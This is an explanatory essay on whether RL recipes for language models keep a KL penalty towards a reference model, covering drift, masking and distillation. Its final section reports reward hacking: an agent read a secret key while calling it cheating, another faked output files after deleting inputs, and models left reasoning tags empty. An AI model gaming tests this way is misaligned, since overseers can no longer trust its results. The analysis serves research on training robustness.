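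TR-DPO's best models drifted further from the SFT model than DPO's did, but GPT-4 rated them higher for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, so greater drift was not harmful in itself. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, TR-DPO also generally wrote shorter responses than DPO, so moving the reference did not make padding worse there. The exception was a run with soft updates and a very small β, which produced repeated words.

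The NVIDIA run developed a similar fault. In the third stage, after at least one reset, the model suddenly began repeating its answers and failing to stop. Liu, Diao and colleagues had just added new training data, so the reset may not have been responsible. They changed the reward to penalise responses that did not end properly. If they had reset the reference at that point without changing the reward, the penalty for departing from the reference would have preserved the repetition.

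## Why have many recent training recipes dropped the reference model?

Resetting the reference model loosens the anchor but still requires a second model and a penalty. Many developers of reasoning models and agents have removed both.

The move away from the reference model was gradual. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an early open-weight reasoning model, describes training with GRPO and a KL penalty in the loss. DeepSeek's researchers objected to PPO's version, which sums the penalty over every token and so may discourage long responses. If a policy diverges from the reference by 0.01 nats per token and β is 0.05, a 1,000-token answer loses 0.5 points of reward and a 10,000-token answer loses 5. They also expected the policy to change a lot over thousands of steps, so they periodically replaced the reference with the latest policy.

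The papers introducing DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two influential modifications of GRPO, then argued for removing the penalty. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025), a paper on video reasoning, summarises the argument that a good reasoning model may differ greatly from its starting model, which makes the penalty an unnecessary constraint. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical reasoning model trained with β set to zero.

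By 2026, some of the largest open-weight models were being trained with recipes of this kind. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports dropping an existing method's KL term in reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". The objective in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from Moonshot AI, has no SFT reference, and Lambert says the same of the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) set β to zero for agents that use the command line. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which trains models to choose how long to reason, also sets β to zero.

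Other developers kept the penalty. DeepSeek-V3.2 varies its strength by domain. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) uses the traditional reference, a frozen copy of a fine-tuned model. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty so that the model does not forget how to interpret images or write coherently. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) keeps it because training collapsed without it.

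| Recipe | Main use | Penalty towards a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, January 2025 | Reasoning | Yes, with a periodically updated reference |
| *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, April 2025 | Spatial reasoning | Yes, with β as low as 0.0001 |
| *Gazal-R1*, June 2025 | Medical reasoning | No |
| *Scaling Up RL*, 2025 | Reasoning | Yes, with β at 0.0001 and resets |
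| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025 | General | Yes, but weak or absent for some domains |
| *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, January 2026 | Reasoning | Yes, with a frozen reference |
| *GLM-5*, February 2026 | Reasoning stage of a general model | No |
| *Kimi K2.5*, February 2026 | General | No, but it penalises drift from the sampling policy |
| Ivison and colleagues, June 2026 | Command-line agents | No |
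| *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, June 2026 | Questions about images | Yes |
| *Learning When to Think*, August 2026 | Adjusting the length of reasoning | No |

All of these developers publish their methods. Their recipes are not evidence of how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their leading models.

### The reasons developers give

One reason is that, as *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out, tasks with checkable answers do not need a learned reward model, so developers need not keep the policy close to the responses that such a model was trained on. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one works equally well on any response.

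This reason applies to only part of what these models learn. For general tasks, Moonshot's researchers use language models as judges and give them several alternative scoring rubrics to try to reduce reward hacking. The GLM-5 team combines rules, judges and learned reward models in its general training stage, and acknowledges that the learned reward models are more susceptible to hacking. It also adds answers written by human experts to stop the model's style from becoming wordy and formulaic. These measures address some of the problems the anchor was once expected to prevent, but neither team reports comparing them with a KL penalty.

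Developers also say that the KL penalty prevents useful exploration. In *Learning When to Think*, for example, the models have to learn to answer easy questions quickly or to stop reasoning early, which the starting model rarely does. The penalty is largest for these changes because it depends on how rare a behaviour was under the reference model.

Dropping the reference model also saves memory and compute. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, so a frozen copy stored at two bytes per parameter would take about 1.5 terabytes of memory. A copy of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K3* (2026) would take 5.6 terabytes. The reference also has to process every response the policy generates. Running it still takes much less memory and compute than training the policy, because a frozen model needs no gradients or optimiser.

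*Gazal-R1* adds that the policy diverges substantially with or without a penalty. That is a good reason to drop the reference model and save memory, but it fits poorly with the claim that the penalty slows learning, because a penalty too weak to restrain the policy cannot slow it much. Which description is right depends on β, how the developers implement the penalty and how long they train.

### What happened when developers removed the penalty

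Several teams tested removing the penalty, with different results. Doing so improved performance in *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1*, but in the visual-spatial experiments it easily led to collapse, which a β of only 0.0001 prevented.

k3's very strong pull on tokens that have become rare may explain this result, as it may for the NVIDIA run, which used the same β. If the researchers put k3 in the loss, the penalty would barely affect ordinary changes, but it would stop the policy from almost eliminating tokens that the reference uses. The researchers suggest only that the result may be specific to this kind of problem.

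*APO* (2025) helps explain why results differ. It trained a model that handles both images and text, with and without the penalty. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and reached better reasoning scores, but its performance later began to decline. With it, reasoning improved more slowly and steadily, and scores on general benchmarks were consistently higher. A short experiment that measured only reasoning would therefore favour removing the penalty, while a longer one or a broader set of tests might favour keeping it. *APO* attributes the decline to forgetting, although other experiments have found little forgetting in reinforcement learning without a penalty.

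Ivison and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their agents carry out tasks such as debugging programs and processing files, often in more than 20 steps, and automatic tests decide the reward. Runs often collapsed after about 300 training steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe, but the overall reward was lower than in runs without it. The researchers don't report β or the size of the difference, so it's unclear whether another β would have been better.

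They also guarded against collapse with fewer resources, by evaluating the model every 100 steps and keeping the version that did best on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks. A collapse at step 400 would waste compute but leave the version from step 300 intact. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, early stopping provided much of the benefit the penalty could offer.

Without an anchor, the final recipe raised the success rate of Qwen 3.5 9B from 49.4% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite and from 20.5% to 29.6% on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. An earlier version of the trained model also improved on tasks outside its training, from 44.0% to 53.5% on software repairs and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics. However, the researchers did not report these outside tests for a model trained with the penalty.

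### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Many recipes without an anchor still limit how far the policy can differ from the sampling policy, which generated its training responses. In large training runs, the two differ partly because one set of machines generates responses while another updates the parameters, so the responses come from a slightly outdated copy. The two sets of machines also run different software, which can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the parameters are identical.

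These differences distort the updates. Reinforcement learning estimates the effect of a change from sampled responses, and the estimate becomes unreliable if the policy being updated would have produced quite different responses. Long tasks make the problem worse. Ivison and colleagues saw more instability once agents took more than 10 turns, and none in pilot experiments with fewer than 5. Lambert, a co-author of that paper, argues that for such agents, drift from the sampling policy has become more pressing than drift from the initial model.

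PPO's clip was an early limit of this kind. The newer methods mostly use a mask, which ignores a token altogether when the two probabilities are too far apart:

- The GLM-5 team divides the training software's probability for a token by the sampling software's, both computed for the policy that generated the response. It ignores the token if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. A token with probabilities of 25% and 10% has a ratio of 2.5, so it has no effect on the update.
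- The Kimi K2.5 team ignores tokens whose log-ratio between the current and sampling policies falls outside a fixed range, whether the response did well or badly. PPO's clip applies only when a change has already gone too far in the direction that the reward favours.
- Ivison and colleagues use divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which looks at the difference between the probabilities instead of their ratio, and set the limit at 0.1. A token that goes from 0.1% to 0.4% stays in the update, although its probability has quadrupled. A token that goes from 50% to 65% does not, although its ratio is only 1.3.

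DPPO reduced the extent of collapse compared with GRPO in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, and the Kimi team found its mask essential for stable training on long tasks that use tools.

Like PPO's clip, these limits restrict how fast the policy changes but not how far it drifts in total, so they cannot replace an anchor to the SFT model. Ivison and colleagues allowed the sampling policy to be at most four steps out of date. Over a 500-step run, a behaviour can therefore grow from rare to universal without triggering the mask if it grows slowly enough.

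The masks also don't correct the reward model's errors. If a response exploits a faulty test and both sets of software give its tokens the same probabilities, every token passes the mask and the exploit gets its full reward.

Kimi K2.5's objective goes a little further by subtracting a penalty for each token:

$$\tau \left(\log \frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the sampling policy, $y_i$ is the token, with its preceding text omitted, and τ is a coefficient. This is 2τ times the k2 estimator, with the sampling policy as the reference. Lambert's description of the Kimi recipes as having no KL penalty is therefore correct only if it means a penalty towards a fixed model.

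*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* describes the training of the earlier models Kimi K1.5 and K2 as policy mirror descent. Each round of this method solves a KL-penalised problem with the latest policy as the reference, which amounts to resetting the reference after every round. If the penalty coefficient τ were 10 and every round reached its optimum, 200 rounds would produce the same policy as a single round from the original model with a β of 0.05.

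### The reference model returns as a teacher

Some developers who dropped the penalty use frozen models again at the end of training. The GLM-5 team trained its model on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation, and found that each stage could weaken skills from earlier ones. To counter this, the team used on-policy distillation, in which the policy generates responses and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives them. The teachers were the final versions of the model from the earlier stages.

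In place of a reward, each token receives

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_i)}{\pi(y_i)}$$

The average of this quantity over the policy's own tokens is the negative of the KL divergence from the policy to the teacher. The final stage is therefore a KL penalty without a reward, and its reference is the teacher rather than the supervised fine-tuned model.

The main difference from the usual anchor is that a teacher from the end of the reasoning stage preserves what the policy learned in that stage, whereas an SFT model pulls the policy back towards its behaviour before reinforcement learning. The team takes prompts from each teacher's own training set, so the pull, unlike InstructGPT's penalty, applies to the skills the team wants to recover. However, a teacher that learned to exploit a reward during its own training would pass the exploit on to the policy.

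DeepSeek uses distillation more extensively in DeepSeek-V4. It trains separate specialists by supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then combines them into one model by on-policy distillation. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers compare the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, because estimates based only on the sampled token can be noisy and make training unstable. To make this practical, they load each teacher's parameters only when needed and store some of its intermediate results.

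Saving memory probably isn't the only reason teams drop the reference model. Developers of very large models will run additional frozen models when they expect enough benefit, so a team that drops the reference to save memory has probably also decided that keeping it would help little.

### Are automatic checks really hard to exploit?

The case for removing the anchor relies heavily on the claim that verifiable rewards are hard to exploit. This is largely true for mathematics problems with a single numerical answer, but much less true for code, where a reward usually means that a program passed a limited set of tests.

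Ivison and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review the 14,601 tasks they had originally generated. It classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce the correct solution, and another 10.9% as revealing the answer in the files given to the agent. It found only 7.7% to be free of problems. The researchers then had the same model repair the tasks.

The researchers appear to have compared training with and without a KL penalty before these repairs, which makes the lower reward in the penalised runs harder to interpret. The extra reward in the unpenalised runs may have come partly from real solutions and partly from incomplete ones that the tests wrongly accepted. Scores on separate benchmarks could have distinguished the two, but the researchers report only the reward.

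*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked for such errors by running programs. It examined 873 recorded solutions from the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model for repairing software. In 19.4% of them, the change to the code passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a situation the problem report described. The audit also found that language models are poor at repairing tests. Of the new tests they wrote, 61.9% rejected the correct fix. Ivison and colleagues did not have their repaired tests reviewed a second time, so their repaired tasks may have similar faults.

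Trained models do try to exploit such gaps. On a cryptography task, Ivison and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter agent read the secret key directly from the program instead of working it out. The agent wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating, but that the instructions did not forbid it. On another task, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then created placeholder files and wrote the expected results by hand. The benchmark's tests caught both attempts, which scored zero. The researchers found only these two clear cases in a light check, and did not compare the agent with one trained under a penalty.

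Models can also exploit format rules. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model sometimes left its reasoning tags empty, which still satisfied the format rule. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses earned it by repeating the empty tags. This recipe keeps a weak KL penalty, which probably does not prevent such behaviour.

None of these studies measured how often a policy exploited faulty tests at different values of β. The closest comparison is the GSM8K experiment with a weak judge, where the penalty prevented a collapse in accuracy. But a policy can exploit a language model judge in different ways than it exploits code tests, so the result may not carry over.

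The formula for the optimal policy gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose a reference model fixes a bug properly 20% of the time, passes the tests with a faulty fix 5% of the time and fails 75% of the time. Both kinds of fix earn a reward of 1. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy almost always passes, with proper fixes 80% of the time and faulty ones 20%. The anchor preserves the 4:1 ratio of proper to faulty fixes, but faulty fixes become four times as common as in the reference model.

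The anchor does discourage a complete switch to faulty fixes. Compared with the 80–20 policy, always using the faulty fix would add 1.6 nats of divergence, which lowers the objective by 0.08. If the faulty fix also worked on harder tasks and raised the pass rate by more than 8 percentage points, the switch would still raise the objective. At a β of 0.0001, an increase of less than 0.02 percentage points would be enough.

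The anchor is easier to justify against exploits that the reference almost never produces, but only with a larger β than most of these recipes use. Suppose the model cannot solve a task properly, and one in a million of the reference's responses passes by detecting the test and printing the expected output. The optimal policy uses this exploit 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05, but only 2% of the time at β = 0.1. GRPO's scaling weakens the anchor's restraint further when successes are rare. If one response in a group of 32 passes, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it more than five times the weight of a success in a group where half pass.

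With a β of 0.1, the KL penalty would restrain a correct solution that started out at a probability of one in a million just as strongly as an equally rare way of cheating. Developers of reasoning models want to make some very rare responses common. Better tests can separate original proofs from original ways of cheating, which the penalty cannot do, so the quality of the tests matters more than the anchor when developers train models to do things they could rarely do before.
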